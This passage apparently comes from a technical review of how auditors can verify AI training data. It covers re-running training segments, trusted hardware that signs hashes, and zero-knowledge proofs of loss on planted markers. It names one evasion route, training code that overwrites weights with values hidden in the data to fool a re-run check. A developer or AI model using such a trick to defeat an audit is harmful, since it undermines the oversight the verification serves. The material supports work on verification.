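The method does not cover reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot hash training texts that the model has not yet written. Developers using the method also cannot choose the order of documents by hand, though they can still train in stages if they use a new seed for each stage. Choi and colleagues found that the trace of recent documents was clearer in larger models, but they tested no model with more than 1 billion weights, and the trace seemed weaker near the end of training.

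*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies another loophole. The supposed training code could overwrite the weights with values hidden in the data, and a re-run would reproduce the same weights. An auditor therefore has to read the code as well as run it.

Later proposals mostly address confidentiality and overhead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running segments of the training run in a data centre that both sides trust, so that the developer doesn't have to give its data to the auditor. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a fine-tuning system that records cryptographic commitments while the job runs at full speed on ordinary hardware. Clients can later have sampled parts of the job recomputed in a protected area of a processor. This makes spot checks more practical, but they can still miss small additions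 to the data.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Secure hardware could in principle remove the need for sampling. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. It can issue a signed statement identifying the program it ran. If that program hashes the training files as it reads them, the auditor can link those files to the finished weights. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a training platform that signs records containing such hashes, but so far it handles only tables and images, not language models. The auditor would still need the files to check their contents.

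Scale is the main obstacle. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes training large models entirely inside the widely available processor-based environments as often impractical. Its design runs the heavy computation on an unprotected graphics chip and rechecks random parts. Nvidia's newer chips extend the protection to the graphics processor and the links between chips (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). This makes protected training of larger models more plausible, but an auditor should not assume that a developer has used it.

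Cryptographic proofs of training are much further from practical use. A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image network. The final stage of OLMo 2 1B's base training had 23,852 steps. Proving them all at 15 minutes each would take about 248 days, even if a language model's training step were no harder to prove than VGG-11's.

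In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer instead proves a finished model's loss on texts chosen by the auditor, without revealing the weights. The developer must commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. An auditor could use this method to test a planted marker when the developer will not release probabilities. Separate proofs for the marker and its 999 alternatives would take about 36 hours. The auditor would also have to confirm that the committed weights are those of the released product, and the proofs would not reveal what else the developer had trained on.
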